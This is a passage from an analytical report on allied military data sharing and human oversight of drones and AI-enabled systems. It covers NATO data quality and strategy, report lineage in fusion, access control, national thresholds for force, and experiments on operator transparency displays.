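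A false match can do more harm than a missing one, because a search then returns the wrong things without warning. Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, tested mappings between the British government's Information Exchange Standard and vocabularies from civilian fields such as building and energy. After review and correction, the mappings to three building vocabularies each passed a logical check. When Rovai merged all three, nothing could belong to five of the categories, because "floor" had different meanings in the British standard and one of the building vocabularies. The clash showed up only when a third vocabulary added rules about which categories cannot overlap, and rejecting one mapping fixed it.

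The study used civilian data, but a coalition could easily make the same kind of mistake. Country A's systems might use "hostile" for a boat that someone has identified as an enemy, and country B's for any boat that behaves threateningly. If each country checks its own translation to NATO's vocabulary, both translations may pass. A coalition should therefore test all its vocabularies together, as Rovai recommends for civilian data. Even then, the logical check finds only contradictions. If the two meanings of "hostile" don't conflict with any rule in the vocabularies, people will have to find the difference by comparing the definitions or trying real examples.

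Policy debates have a looser version of this problem. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, complain that a word like "autonomy" means different things to a general, an engineer and a lawyer. They are mostly concerned with governance rather than data. But a display that gives a drone's mode as "autonomous" is also ambiguous, because Hawley and the Pentagon define the word differently.

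### Checking the boat's position

The headquarters now has the report and needs to know whether it is good enough to use. The public version of the Data Quality Framework, which NATO approved on 6 August 2025, lists seven dimensions of data quality (NATO, 2025). The questions in the table apply those dimensions to the boat.

| Dimension | Question about the boat report |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How far could the drone have misplaced the boat, and how often is its classifier wrong? |
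| Completeness | Does the report give speed, course and time of measurement? |
| Consistency | Does the frigate's radar show a boat in the same place? |
| Uniqueness | Has the same sighting arrived twice by different routes? |
| Timeliness | How old is the position? |
| Validity | Does the position follow the agreed format and units? |
| Granularity | Has any system rounded the position, for example to the nearest kilometre? |

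Timeliness is the easiest to calculate. If the report appears on the headquarters' display at 02:14:20, it is 20 seconds old. At 15 metres per second, the boat may be 15 × 20 = 300 metres from where the display shows it, plus any error in the original measurement. If a fishing boat is 250 metres from the symbol, the symbol could be closer to the fishing boat than to the boat it represents.

Many displays move the symbol along the boat's last known course to compensate. If the boat holds its course and speed, this removes the error. If the boat turned back just after the photograph, the display shows it up to 300 metres ahead of where it was photographed when it is up to 300 metres behind, so the error can approach 600 metres. The correction reduces the error on average but increases it when someone is trying to evade the drone. A display could show estimated positions differently from measured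 ones, or draw a circle that grows until the next report.

Whether 300 metres is too much depends on the decision. NATO's reference architecture distinguishes the quality of the data itself from its fitness for a particular decision. An error of 300 metres hardly matters to someone sending another drone for a closer look, because that drone can search when it arrives. Someone who needs the boat's position to within 50 metres can use a report for only about three seconds, even if the original measurement was perfect. A report on an anchored ship might remain usable for an hour.

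Under the framework, users should choose indicators that suit the type of data and its use, so someone has to set the 50-metre limit, preferably before the patrol. The software can then grey out the symbol or block its transfer to a weapon once the report is too old.

A drone that has lost GPS, the satellite navigation system, might send a position that is only one second old but a kilometre out. Zuber and Herr (2026) report in *Fusion on paper or in practice?* that GPS jamming affected 85 per cent of flights into and out of Estonia. The age of a report and its likely position error should therefore be separate fields, and a good value in one should not hide a bad value in the other.

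### What happens when software combines reports

The headquarters also has a radar track from the frigate and a report of an attack craft from a third ally, C. Fusion software combines these with the report from B's drone into a single symbol. The agreement between the three reports may be misleading, because C may have copied its report from the drone's. Agreement between reports was also misleading in the F/A-18 shootdown.

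The effect can be large. Suppose that, of 100 fast boats, 50 are attack craft and 50 are harmless. The drone's software correctly labels 40 of the attack craft but also labels 10 of the harmless boats as attack craft. Of its 50 reports of attack craft, 40 are therefore correct, or 80 per cent.

A second sensor that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would confirm 32 of the 40 real attack craft and only 2 of the 10 harmless boats. When both sensors report an attack craft, they would be right in 32 of 34 cases, or about 94 per cent.

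If the second report is only a copy of the first, it "confirms" all 50 boats, and the true figure stays at 80 per cent. Software that treats the copy as independent will still show 94 per cent. This implies that false alarms have fallen from one in five to about one in seventeen, although the copy adds no new information about the boat.

The remedy is to record where each report came from. NATO uses "provenance" for the origin and history of data, and "lineage" for how it moves and changes across systems. If C's copy keeps its lineage, the fusion software can trace it to B's drone and count it only once. The lineage should include the software and its version as well as the sensor, because two drones that run the same classifier may both mistake the same unusual fishing boat for an attack craft.

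Lineage also helps with corrections. At 02:20, one of B's analysts looks at the photograph and changes the label to "fishing boat". B's catalogue now has the right label, but C still has the old report and the headquarters still has a symbol based on it. B can use the lineage record to find everyone who used the report and send them the correction, which they might otherwise miss.

Fusion can also improve or degrade the quality of data, so the framework recommends checking quality at each stage, from the raw sensor reading to the finished product. A good system would let the commander open the symbol and see the photograph, the radar track, the time of each, and a note that C's report was a copy. If the system showed just a single confidence figure, the commander could only accept or reject the software's conclusion.

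### NATO's seven data principles

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, approved the Data Strategy for the Alliance in February 2025. The strategy sets out seven principles for new data systems. It covers military data in general, so the right-hand column is inference.

| Principle | What it requires | What it adds to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverable | Authorised people and systems can search for data and see that it exists | The headquarters learns that a drone saw the boat |
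| Accessible | Authorised users can obtain the data | An overseer can read the report itself instead of a summary |
| Trusted | Users can assess the integrity of data and of the systems behind it | A commander has grounds to believe or doubt a report |
| Regulated | Owners manage data under international agreements and NATO rules | Overseers know which rules the owner should have followed |
| Interoperable and curated | Data and systems work across the allies and NATO's own bodies | B's report keeps its meaning on A's display |
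| Shared | Data goes to authorised users in a way that helps them work together | People outside the drone's chain of command can spot a mistake |
| Secure | Owners control and protect data throughout its life | An enemy finds it harder to alter a report |

None of these principles directly requires data to be correct or recent. "Trusted" comes closest, but it only gives users the means to judge the data. A report can be easy to find, available to every ally and well protected, but still be 20 minutes old. In the reference architecture, NATO partly fills this gap by adding "quality managed data" to the same seven principles.

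Some of the principles also conflict. The headquarters can cite "shared" to request the reports from B's drone, and B can cite "secure" to withhold them. The strategy leaves much of that choice to the data's owner, who sets rules that stay attached to the data when it is shared.

The Pentagon's 2020 data strategy set seven goals similar to NATO's: data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. "Understandable" is only implicit in NATO's list and is a useful addition for oversight. "Linked" is also useful, because a contact report is easier to check if it leads to the related photograph.

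In September 2025, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris adapted the goals for Collaborative Combat Aircraft in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*. They proposed rating an aircraft's data against seven criteria before a mission, to show the commander how much risk it carries. By their account, the Army judges Patriot units' readiness only by maintenance and equipment replacement. A battery with a perfect radar but no usable picture of friendly aircraft could therefore count as ready.

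In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy that puts speed first, according to the US Government Accountability Office report *Artificial Intelligence*. Suppliers should therefore check whether the 2020 goals still apply before writing them into a design.

### When NATO's digital strategy becomes mandatory

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 sits above the data strategy and covers networks, cloud computing, AI and training as well as data. NATO tells its own commands and agencies that they "shall strive" to meet the strategy's objectives and apply its principles, but only advises and "strongly" encourages member countries to align with them.

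Countries must follow this advice when they join a federated network that NATO sets up for a NATO-led operation or for strategic political and military consultation. In such a network, countries connect their own systems under common rules. The strategy is only advice to A and B while they organise the patrol over the strait themselves, but A has to comply if NATO takes over the patrol and the frigate joins the mission's network.

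That is late to start, because although a navy can change a password policy in a week, rebuilding a control station to produce the right metadata takes longer. NATO wants forces to be interoperable "from the outset", which will happen only if countries follow the advice years before it becomes binding.

Under another clause, which seems to apply earlier, national digital systems "shall comply" with agreed interoperability standards if they belong to forces assigned to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe or to forces that NATO expects to use in its defence plans. It is unclear how this fits with the clause that makes the principles advisory. The safest reading for a navy is that a frigate with a role in NATO's plans should meet the standards from the start, whatever their exact legal force.

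Even the mandatory part does not require a country to share particular data. The strategy includes a promise to preserve "national data sovereignty", so B could meet every technical standard and still withhold its drone's reports from the frigate.

### What Maven's new status means

NATO's Maven Smart System is the most prominent working example of this approach. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes it as an AI-enabled platform that connects command and control systems across the NATO Enterprise, meaning NATO's own commands and agencies, not all its members' forces. It can work with different AI models, including those from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta.

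The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. NATO's communications agency confirmed that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO's security accreditation board cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so staff may use it for real missions as well as exercises.

"Technical" here means that the system works as the command specified. It has not yet been rolled out to all of the command's subordinate headquarters. The announcement gives no figures for how often the system misses or misidentifies something, and does not mention direct links to national drones. It describes Maven's use in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where it automated the scripting of events and the responses of the opposing force. This saves the organisers a lot of work, but is much easier than deciding whether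 a boat is hostile.

The American Maven programme is older than NATO's system. GAO describes it as a project from 2017 that detects and identifies objects in images and video. Its results provide little evidence of how well NATO's system performs.

A report from B's drone would presumably pass through the frigate and a headquarters' command system before reaching NATO's Maven, and several programs might change it along the way. It is unclear whether Maven's users can trace a report back to the drone, or whether users of Mainsail, the tool in the Baltic trial, can do so. If two headquarters use different AI models to summarise the same reports, they may get different answers, so the lineage should also name the model.

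### Whether more shared data improves oversight

The Tornado shootdown is a good argument for sharing data, because other units had information that the battery's crew needed. Better sharing can also make forces much faster. Zuber and Herr cite Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines satellite images, radar and drone reconnaissance. It reportedly cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from about 72 hours to about two minutes. This is strong evidence that combined data speeds up attacks, but not that people oversee them better. With two minutes instead of 72 hours, a person has little time to ask for another photograph and depends mostly on what is already on the screen.

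NATO often cannot combine its members' data because they have not shared it. Zuber and Herr argue that the alliance has enough sensors, and that its problems are speed, integration and trust. Its 32 members run separate intelligence processes, and each decides what to share, when and with whom. NATO cannot compel them to contribute sensitive intelligence. Zuber and Herr want NATO to require interoperability standards for all new surveillance and reconnaissance equipment. This would remove many technical obstacles to sharing, but members could still choose not to share.

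Partial sharing creates its own risk because an incomplete map looks the same as a complete one. If B withholds the feeds from two of its drones, the commander sees fewer boats and may conclude that the strait is quiet. A list of the included feeds and when each last sent data would help a lot. B may be willing to disclose that a feed exists even if it will not share the contents.

Allied Command Transformation has a more ambitious vision, in which a ship's commander and an air operations centre draw the same real-time intelligence from "the same trusted source". This would prevent many arguments about whose map is right. But when the source is wrong, both would have the same wrong information, and neither could discover the mistake by calling the other. Separate systems sometimes disagree, which gives people a reason to check.

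Enemies can exploit a shared source too. Zuber and Herr warn that commercial and open-source data is vulnerable to manipulation, and Hayhurst and colleagues worry that an enemy could corrupt sensors to feed false data to autonomous aircraft. A false report that might mislead one ship in a fragmented system could reach every headquarters within seconds in a well-connected one. Copies without lineage would make the report look better supported as it spread.

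Sharing data probably improves oversight when it brings in an independent source in time for the decision. The frigate's own radar track is more useful to the commander than ten copies of the drone's report, and the original photograph may be more useful than either. But the evidence consists mostly of accidents, design arguments and figures about speed, none of which measures how well people catch mistakes. A fairly inexpensive trial could measure this. One team would see only the combined symbols, and another would also see the age, sensor and lineage of every report behind them. The organisers would insert false reports and count how many each team caught.

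## Who may see the data and whose rules apply in a coalition

The commander of A's frigate can open the photograph behind a symbol only with permission from B, which owns the photograph because its drone took it. The older way to enforce such decisions is to protect the network. People with an account can see most of what is on it, so allies need a separate network for each group of partners. "Data-centric security" protects each piece of data instead. MCDC's *Multinational Multi-Domain Command and Control Interoperability* (2024), a study by a US-led programme with 20 contributing countries and organisations, predicts that this will reduce the number of networks an operation needs and the time it takes to pass information between them.

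### How a system decides who may see a photograph

Suppose the commander asks for the photograph at 02:15. Software can make the decision in six steps without involving anyone at B's headquarters:

1. The commander signs in at a console on the frigate. A issued the commander's credentials, so B's system has to trust A's assurance about who this is.
2. The system checks the console, for example whether its security software is up to date.
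3. It collects the commander's attributes, such as nationality, security clearance, post and current mission.
4. It reads the confidentiality label on the photograph and checks that the label belongs to that photograph.
5. It compares the attributes with the label under B's policy.
6. It releases the photograph, releases a reduced version or refuses, and records the decision.

This method is called attribute-based access control. B's policy might require that the person's clearance is at least as high as the photograph's classification, that their country is on the release list, that they work on the patrol or support it, and that their device is approved. Someone who failed only the country condition would get a reduced version of the photograph, and anyone who failed another condition would be refused.

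| Who asks | What the system finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A's commander, at the ship's console | All four conditions met | The photograph |
| An officer from C, at NATO's maritime headquarters | Cleared and supporting the patrol, but C is not on the list | The boat's position and the time, without the photograph |
| A's commander, on a personal tablet | The right person on an unapproved device | Refusal |

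The reduced version should show the officer from C that B withheld a photograph.

STANAG 4774 sets the syntax of the label so that software from any country can find the classification and the release list. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), the standard that STANAG 4778 covers, describes different types and strengths of binding between a label and its data. A weak binding might be a separate file that names the photograph it belongs to. A strong one uses a cryptographic signature that covers both, so the check fails if someone swaps the photograph or changes "secret" to "unclassified". NATO's catalogue of security products includes the *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, which creates and verifies such labels.

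A label can have a valid signature and still be wrong. If B's software marks every photograph "secret, B only" by default, the labels will pass every check and the frigate's crew will see none of the photographs.

Isode (2023), a software company, writes that NATO is moving to make STANAG 4774 labels mandatory. A NATO standards profile already includes them in the fifth set of specifications for Federated Mission Networking, the framework allies use to join their networks for an operation. A navy that expects to join such a network should therefore plan for the labels now.

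Labels are harder to apply when software combines data. Suppose the photograph may go to A, B and C, but the frigate's radar track may go only to A and B. A symbol that uses both may go only to countries on both lists, which excludes C. Each added source can only shorten the list or leave it unchanged, so the fewest allies may see the symbol with the most evidence behind it. The software could publish a second symbol for C based on the photograph alone, as long as it lowers the stated confidence to reflect the missing radar data.

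### Zero trust and control by the owner

Under "zero trust", a system keeps checking people and devices even when they are already inside the network. The NATO digital strategy pairs this with "least privilege access", which gives users only the access their work requires. An intruder who took over one console on the frigate would then see only what that console's user may see, and the system might detect the odd behaviour and end the session.

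If the frigate has to contact an identity service ashore for every check, the commander loses B's pictures whenever that link fails. Keeping a copy of the permissions on board avoids this, but someone whose access B withdrew an hour ago may still get in. For data used to prevent collisions and friendly fire, relying on an outdated copy is probably less risky than losing the data.

Under NATO's data strategy, when country B shares a photograph with country A, B's rules stay attached to it, so A may hold the photograph but have no right to pass it to country C. This works only if A's systems enforce the rules in the photograph's label, or if B encrypts the file and controls who gets the key. Neither measure prevents an officer who has seen the photograph from describing it to someone in C.

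Originator control is a problem for oversight because it also lets B restrict the data that would show its own drone misbehaving. Before the patrol, A's commander should insist on a short list of data that B may not withhold while its drones are under the frigate's control. A reasonable minimum would be each drone's position, its mode and the order it is following.

The same strategy calls for allies to balance the responsibility to share with the need to know. Under a strict need-to-know rule, B refuses a request unless the person asking can show a reason for it. This protects secrets but assumes that people know what to ask for. MCDC instead recommends "need-to-share" policies. B still has reason to be cautious, because a sharp photograph shows from how far away B's camera can identify a boat. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also warns of political barriers to sharing the sensitive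 data that states need to develop and operate AI systems.

The default for sharing should probably depend on the type of data. B loses little by sharing its drones' positions and planned routes, and an ally without that information may fly into a drone or shoot it down. Full-resolution images and data on how well B's classifier performs are more sensitive, but a reduced version will often be enough. Withholding identification codes from an ally's air defence crew would protect very little. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked such codes.

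### Permission to view, task, stop and authorise force

Access systems can control who may give orders as well as who may see data. For a military drone, four permissions matter, and a person may hold any of them without the others. The last column shows one plausible arrangement for the patrol.

| Permission | What the holder may do | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| View | Receive the drone's data | A's commander and B's headquarters |
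| Task | Give the drone a job, such as a new search area | A's commander, within B's limits, and B's headquarters |
| Stop | Interrupt the drone and make it hold, return or land | B's headquarters |
| Authorise force | Approve an attack | A's commander for A's weapons only |

The levels in STANAG 4586 describe what a control station can technically do. The frigate's station may be able to stop B's drone even though the station's operator has no right to do so.

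B has placed its drones under the frigate's control, but that may not include the right to stop them. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), countries transfer authority over their forces conditionally, with limits on function, time and place, and the people they send remain under national "full command". Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received. If B kept the right to stop its drones, A's admiral does not have it and cannot pass it to A's commander.

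The doctrine also describes "coordinating authority", which lets a commander require others to consult but not to agree. If they cannot agree, the commander refers the matter to a higher authority. This works for settling the next day's search areas but is too slow for a dispute that lasts two minutes.

Suppose that at 02:30 the frigate's helicopter takes off to inspect the boat, while B's drone follows the boat towards the frigate at the helicopter's height. The helicopter flies at 50 metres per second and the drone at 30. They are 8 kilometres apart, so they will meet in 8,000 ÷ 80 = 100 seconds. The commander sends the drone a new search area, but its software finishes its current task before starting a new one. Only a stop order would work, but B's duty officer takes three minutes to answer and act. The commander can still turn the helicopter away, but would not have that option if the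 drone were flying towards an airliner.

B may have had good reasons to keep the right to stop the drone to itself. A drone that circles for too long runs out of fuel, and one that lands in the wrong place may end up in enemy hands. But a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken task, and far less than a mistaken attack, so for surveillance drones it makes sense for allies to share the right to stop more widely than the right to task. This reasoning doesn't extend to a weapon that is defending a ship from missiles, because stopping it can get the crew killed.

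### Emergency access and its cost

B could instead give the frigate the right to stop B's drones only in an emergency. The commander would declare the emergency and give a reason, the drone would hold its position, and B's headquarters would get an immediate alert. The right would expire after, say, ten minutes, and the two countries would review each use. The permission needs to be stored on the drone before the patrol, because asking B during the emergency would bring back the three-minute delay.

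An enemy could exploit any emergency route. Someone who stole the frigate's emergency credential could halt all three of B's drones just before sending a boat through the strait. Crews may also start using the emergency route for routine work because it is quicker. Requiring two people to approve each use would reduce both risks but take up some of the 100 seconds. Limiting what the credential can do is probably better. If it can only make one drone at a time hold or return, a thief could still blind part of the patrol but could not steer a drone into the ship.

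Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) that anyone running a combined force should be able to halt any of its autonomous systems through one common, tested procedure, whichever country owns them. This seems technically feasible, because the Australian, British and US navies have already controlled one another's autonomous systems in exercises. A single procedure would be easier to remember under stress, but a flaw in it would expose every ally's systems.

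### Whose threshold governs a shared attack

The fourth permission is the hardest to share, because countries have different rules for using force. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. NATO's principles require a system to be accountable and governable, but they do not specify which country's rule applies when two allies' systems act together in the same second.

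Oktenli imagines three allies sharing one kill chain. One requires a person to authorise each engagement, another allows autonomous engagement within a pre-approved area, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. In the patrol example, these could be A, B and C. B's drone finds the boat, software on A's frigate passes on its position, and a munition from C's ship attacks it. Responsibility could then fall on C, whose weapon struck the boat, on B, whose data cued the strike, or on the frigate's commander, whose settings fixed the threshold. Oktenli writes that no one has designated any of them as responsible in advance. A cautious ally might learn only later that it took part in an attack its own rules forbid.

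The evidence that real allies differ this much is weaker than the example suggests. Oktenli is right that the wording of US Directive 3000.09 is deliberately flexible. For Germany, Oktenli cites the 2021 coalition agreement, describing it as rejecting lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and committing the government to seek an international ban. That coalition left office in 2025, so its agreement does not establish current policy. The two texts also do not clearly conflict. A weapon that searches one area for twenty minutes on a commander's orders is under some human control and might satisfy both. Neither text requires a person to approve each shot, which is the strictest rule in the example.

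Oktenli also writes that interoperability "has been defined as a property of equipment". NATO's operations doctrine defines it more broadly, with human and procedural dimensions as well as a technical one, but in practice the criticism is partly justified. MCDC recommends 34 actions to improve multinational command and control, on subjects from metadata to staff training, and none deals with reconciling national thresholds for the use of force. MCDC does observe that countries will keep authority over their forces, often attach restrictions and want clear lines of accountability.

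### Testing the most restrictive rule

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before allies field a shared system. The system would then apply the most restrictive declared threshold by default and log which one it applied. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises. The Global Security Review article adds that a declaration would cover the kinds of engagement a state's systems may carry out, the conditions that trigger human review, and the means of recalling a pending action.

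The sensible reading of the three rules above is that an attack may go ahead only if every country's rules would allow it. C's munition would therefore have to wait for a person's approval, as A's rule requires, and the boat would have to be inside B's pre-approved area. Applying only A's rule because it seems the strictest would miss B's limit on area. Combining the rules can leave no attack permitted. If A also had an approved area, in the north of the strait, and B's lay in the south, no attack would satisfy both. Planners can find such a conflict before the patrol by running the declarations against sample cases. They would also have to settle whether an officer from C can give the approval that A's rule requires.

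Deciding which countries' rules count is harder. If every coalition member's rules count, a state that contributes one weather sensor can block an attack by everyone else. If only the rules of countries whose systems are used in the attack count, the software has to track where each piece of data came from. This option also gives C an incentive to leave A's radar and software out of the chain, because C could then escape A's rule and attack under a looser threshold with less evidence.

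The software needs a default for when C hasn't sent a declaration. Assuming that C has no restrictions would recreate the problem that declarations are meant to solve. Blocking all shared attacks would mean that a clerical error at C's ministry could stop the coalition from carrying them out. A better default might be to have a person approve every shared attack until C's declaration arrives. NATO could ask for declarations when it certifies forces before an operation, because that procedure already includes identifying any restrictions on their use. Declarations would also need version numbers and expiry dates, since governments can add restrictions during an operation.

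Urgent self-defence is the most difficult case. A missile that appears 15 kilometres from C's ship, flying at 300 metres per second, will arrive in 50 seconds. One officer may have time to approve one interception, but probably not six. A very strict rule can put a unit out of action, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot did in 2003.

NATO doctrine would not support applying the most restrictive rule here. Neither NATO's rules of engagement nor the procedures in its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* limit the right of individuals and units to defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack. The rule therefore needs an exception for self-defence. But C's threshold in the example already treats the attack on the boat as self-defence, so a broad exception would let C ignore the rule whenever its own threshold was met.

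Drones make the boundary harder to draw. A drone with nobody aboard is property, and according to the operations doctrine, some member states do not allow deadly force to protect property. If the boat's crew fire at B's drone, C might call a lethal response self-defence while A calls it an unlawful killing. A workable exception could let each ship defend itself against attacks on people, using its own weapons under its own country's rules. The shared threshold would still apply to attacks on uncrewed systems.

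Oktenli warns that an enemy can study the differences between allies' rules and provoke the coalition where it hesitates. The Global Security Review article nevertheless proposes that allies "publish" their authority profiles, which would make those differences easier to find. Allies would presumably have to share the detailed thresholds among themselves, under the same labels and release lists as other secrets, and publish only general commitments. Even then, an enemy that worked out the strictest threshold would know when every shared system holds fire.

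### Whether commanders and caveats already settle it

Officers could reply that alliances have dealt with this problem for decades. A national caveat is a restriction a country places on the use of its forces in a coalition. NATO's operations doctrine accepts caveats as a normal result of national law and policy, and requires contingents to tell commanders about them early.

The targeting doctrine also identifies who decides. The operation plan lists the commanders who have "target engagement authority", the power to approve an attack. If the plan permits, they may delegate this power after considering the kind of target, the weapon and the likely harm to civilians. A country can also have a national approval authority at the headquarters, who makes targeting decisions on its behalf and refers anything beyond the delegated limits to the capital. NATO's targeting guidance may be stricter than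 the law of war but never more permissive. Given these arrangements, Oktenli's claim that nobody is designated in advance is too strong, at least for planned attacks.

Existing practice also differs from the proposed rule because a caveat normally binds only the country that issued it. If A's forces may not attack the boat, the commander can give the job to C's. The operations doctrine likewise notes that national views of self-defence may affect which forces a commander uses. Under the most restrictive rule, A's caveat would bind C as well. This would better protect cautious allies from complicity, but the coalition would lose much of its flexibility, and permissive allies might prefer to fight on separate networks.

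Oktenli anticipates the appeal to the commander and argues that autonomous kill chains exist to move faster than a commander's deliberate decision, so invoking the commander "describes the slow system autonomy was built to replace". Oktenli cites NATO's targeting cycle, with its phases and decision points, as proof. But the same doctrine also covers attacks made when there is no time for planned or short-notice targeting, which it calls "combat engagement". These attacks must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement that the North Atlantic Council approved. A commander can also decide beforehand which weapons to connect, where they may operate and when to switch them on.

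The reply works well when one country's unit carries out the whole attack, but less well when the attack combines parts from several countries, because a caveat on B's weapons has no effect if B supplies only the data. A formal coalition with a full targeting staff may notice the problem and fix it, but a patrol arranged between two navies may have no such staff, and Oktenli says that officers often negotiate these matters informally and under time pressure. Oktenli concedes that the problem is "not yet a live crisis", and neither article cites an attack in which it occurred.

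B might get part of what it wants by using the access system to label its drone's reports "surveillance only", so that C's weapon software rejects them as targeting data unless a person at B's headquarters agrees. Each country would then attach its limits to what it contributes, which is closer to how caveats work now than a single threshold for everyone. But the label controls only the data, and once C's crew have seen the boat's position on a map, they can find it again with their own radar.

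## What operators need on the display and what experiments show

Even after the frigate's commander has permission to see the data from B's drones, the crew have to make sense of it, often within seconds and while watching other vehicles. Psychologists call the result "situation awareness", which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three steps: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. An officer might see a boat moving at 15 metres per second, realise it is coming towards the ship, and expect it to arrive in a little over 20 minutes.

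When a drone chooses its own actions, the officer has to understand the drone as well as the boat. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written at the US Army Research Laboratory, adapts Endsley's steps to understanding the drone. An "agent" here is software that pursues goals on its own, and its "transparency" is how well the interface lets an operator understand its intentions, performance, plans and reasoning.

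### Three levels of transparency

The model's three levels cover what the agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. The table shows how a display might present one of B's drones at 02:16, two minutes after it photographed the boat.

| Level | Sample display for B's drone |
|---|---|
| 1. Status | Following contact 7, outside search area. Autonomous mode. Height 300 m above sea level. Fuel for 2 h 10 min. Last report 2 seconds ago. |
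| 2. Reasons | Left search area to keep contact 7 in view. Label "fast attack craft" comes from one photograph (02:14:00) and the boat's speed (15 m/s). No other sensor has confirmed it. |
| 3. Forecast | Boat will pass the frigate between 02:36 and 02:42 if it holds its course. Drone must turn for home by 03:50. In tests, 1 in 5 "fast attack craft" labels was wrong. Tests did not include haze. |

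With only the status line, the commander would know that the drone had left its area but not whether to call it back. That line alone might still satisfy the American requirement for "transparent feedback on system status".

Operators do not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough in an emergency. They also do not expect transparency always to increase trust. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, operators should trust it less. The aim is for operators to accept the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

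Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. Chen and colleagues found that the research was inconsistent but suggested that people understand ranges and graphics better than numerical probabilities. For example, a display could draw a wide band around a boat's predicted path or make a doubtful symbol fainter. One problem with percentages is that a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, although it cuts errors from one in 20 to one in 100.

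They also advise showing military users the chance of success rather than failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when a choice looks like a loss. This advice is questionable when the decision is whether to attack. "80 per cent likely to be an attack craft" and "one in five of these boats is harmless" give the same information, but the second makes the consequence of a mistake clearer. A navy could easily test both wordings.

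The one-in-five figure also depends on what share of the fast boats in the strait are attack craft. In the earlier example, half were, and the software correctly labelled 80 per cent of each kind. If only 10 of 100 fast boats are attack craft, the same software will correctly label 8 of them and mislabel 18 of the 90 harmless boats. Of its 26 warnings, 18 (about seven in ten) will be false. An error rate on a display is therefore misleading unless someone has adjusted it for local traffic.

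### Adding reasons and uncertainty

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model with several uncrewed vehicles. Participants played an operator who sends a mixed group of vehicles on missions. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered one alternative. Participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, sensor coverage and capabilities against the commander's intent and incoming intelligence messages.

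Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plan, and the second added the software's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, with notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong.

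The accuracy figures come from a review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation. The first row of the table was calculated backwards from the reported gains, and the last column combines the two rates for five correct and three incorrect recommendations.

| Display | Accepted a right recommendation | Rejected a wrong recommendation | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
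| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five of the eight missions (62.5 per cent), and participants with the basic display did only slightly better. Showing reasons helped participants accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing uncertainty made almost no difference to acceptance but raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points, which is the more important result for oversight. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no more workload with the fuller displays.

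The conditions made mistakes easier to catch, though. The information supporting the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. Participants also had the outside information they needed to spot each mistake, which the Patriot crews of 2003 did not. The software was wrong in three missions out of eight, often enough to give participants good reason to keep checking it.

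More information did not always help. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while answering messages and watching for threats. Software recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and how many hours ago it was reported.

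According to DST Group, people who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. Adding the report's age cancelled most of the benefit. Response times did not differ.

This weakens the case for showing the age of every report on the screen. DST Group reports that the extra line seemed to create ambiguity. Participants saw a number of hours but had to work out what it implied about the fog. A display could work this out for them. A circle around the boat's possible positions is probably more useful than the report's age, but the experiment did not test this kind of display.

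Other experiments also had mixed results. Selkowitz and colleagues, whose work DST Group reviews, had people monitor a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Forecasts improved participants' understanding of the robot, but the advantage disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. In an online experiment with 180 people, Daronnat et al. (2022) found that explanations at the level of perception improved performance, while explanations at the level of understanding increased trust without improving performance, which is a poor result for oversight.

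Users' preferences can also mislead a navy choosing between displays, because the display crews like best may not be the one they perform best with. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles. When the display showed uncertainty, performance rose but usability appeared to fall.

### Whether the results would hold in combat

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, just over half of them military. Transparency generally helped people who responded to a system's proposals or supervised it with the power to intervene. The evidence was weaker for people who only watched. In two experiments transparency increased workload, and in one with several uncrewed vehicles it slowed responses.

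Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, typically students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Skraaning and Jamieson studied licensed nuclear operators, who are probably a better guide to how a trained crew would perform. These operators responded faster to faults, noticed more of them and reported less workload when the display showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled.

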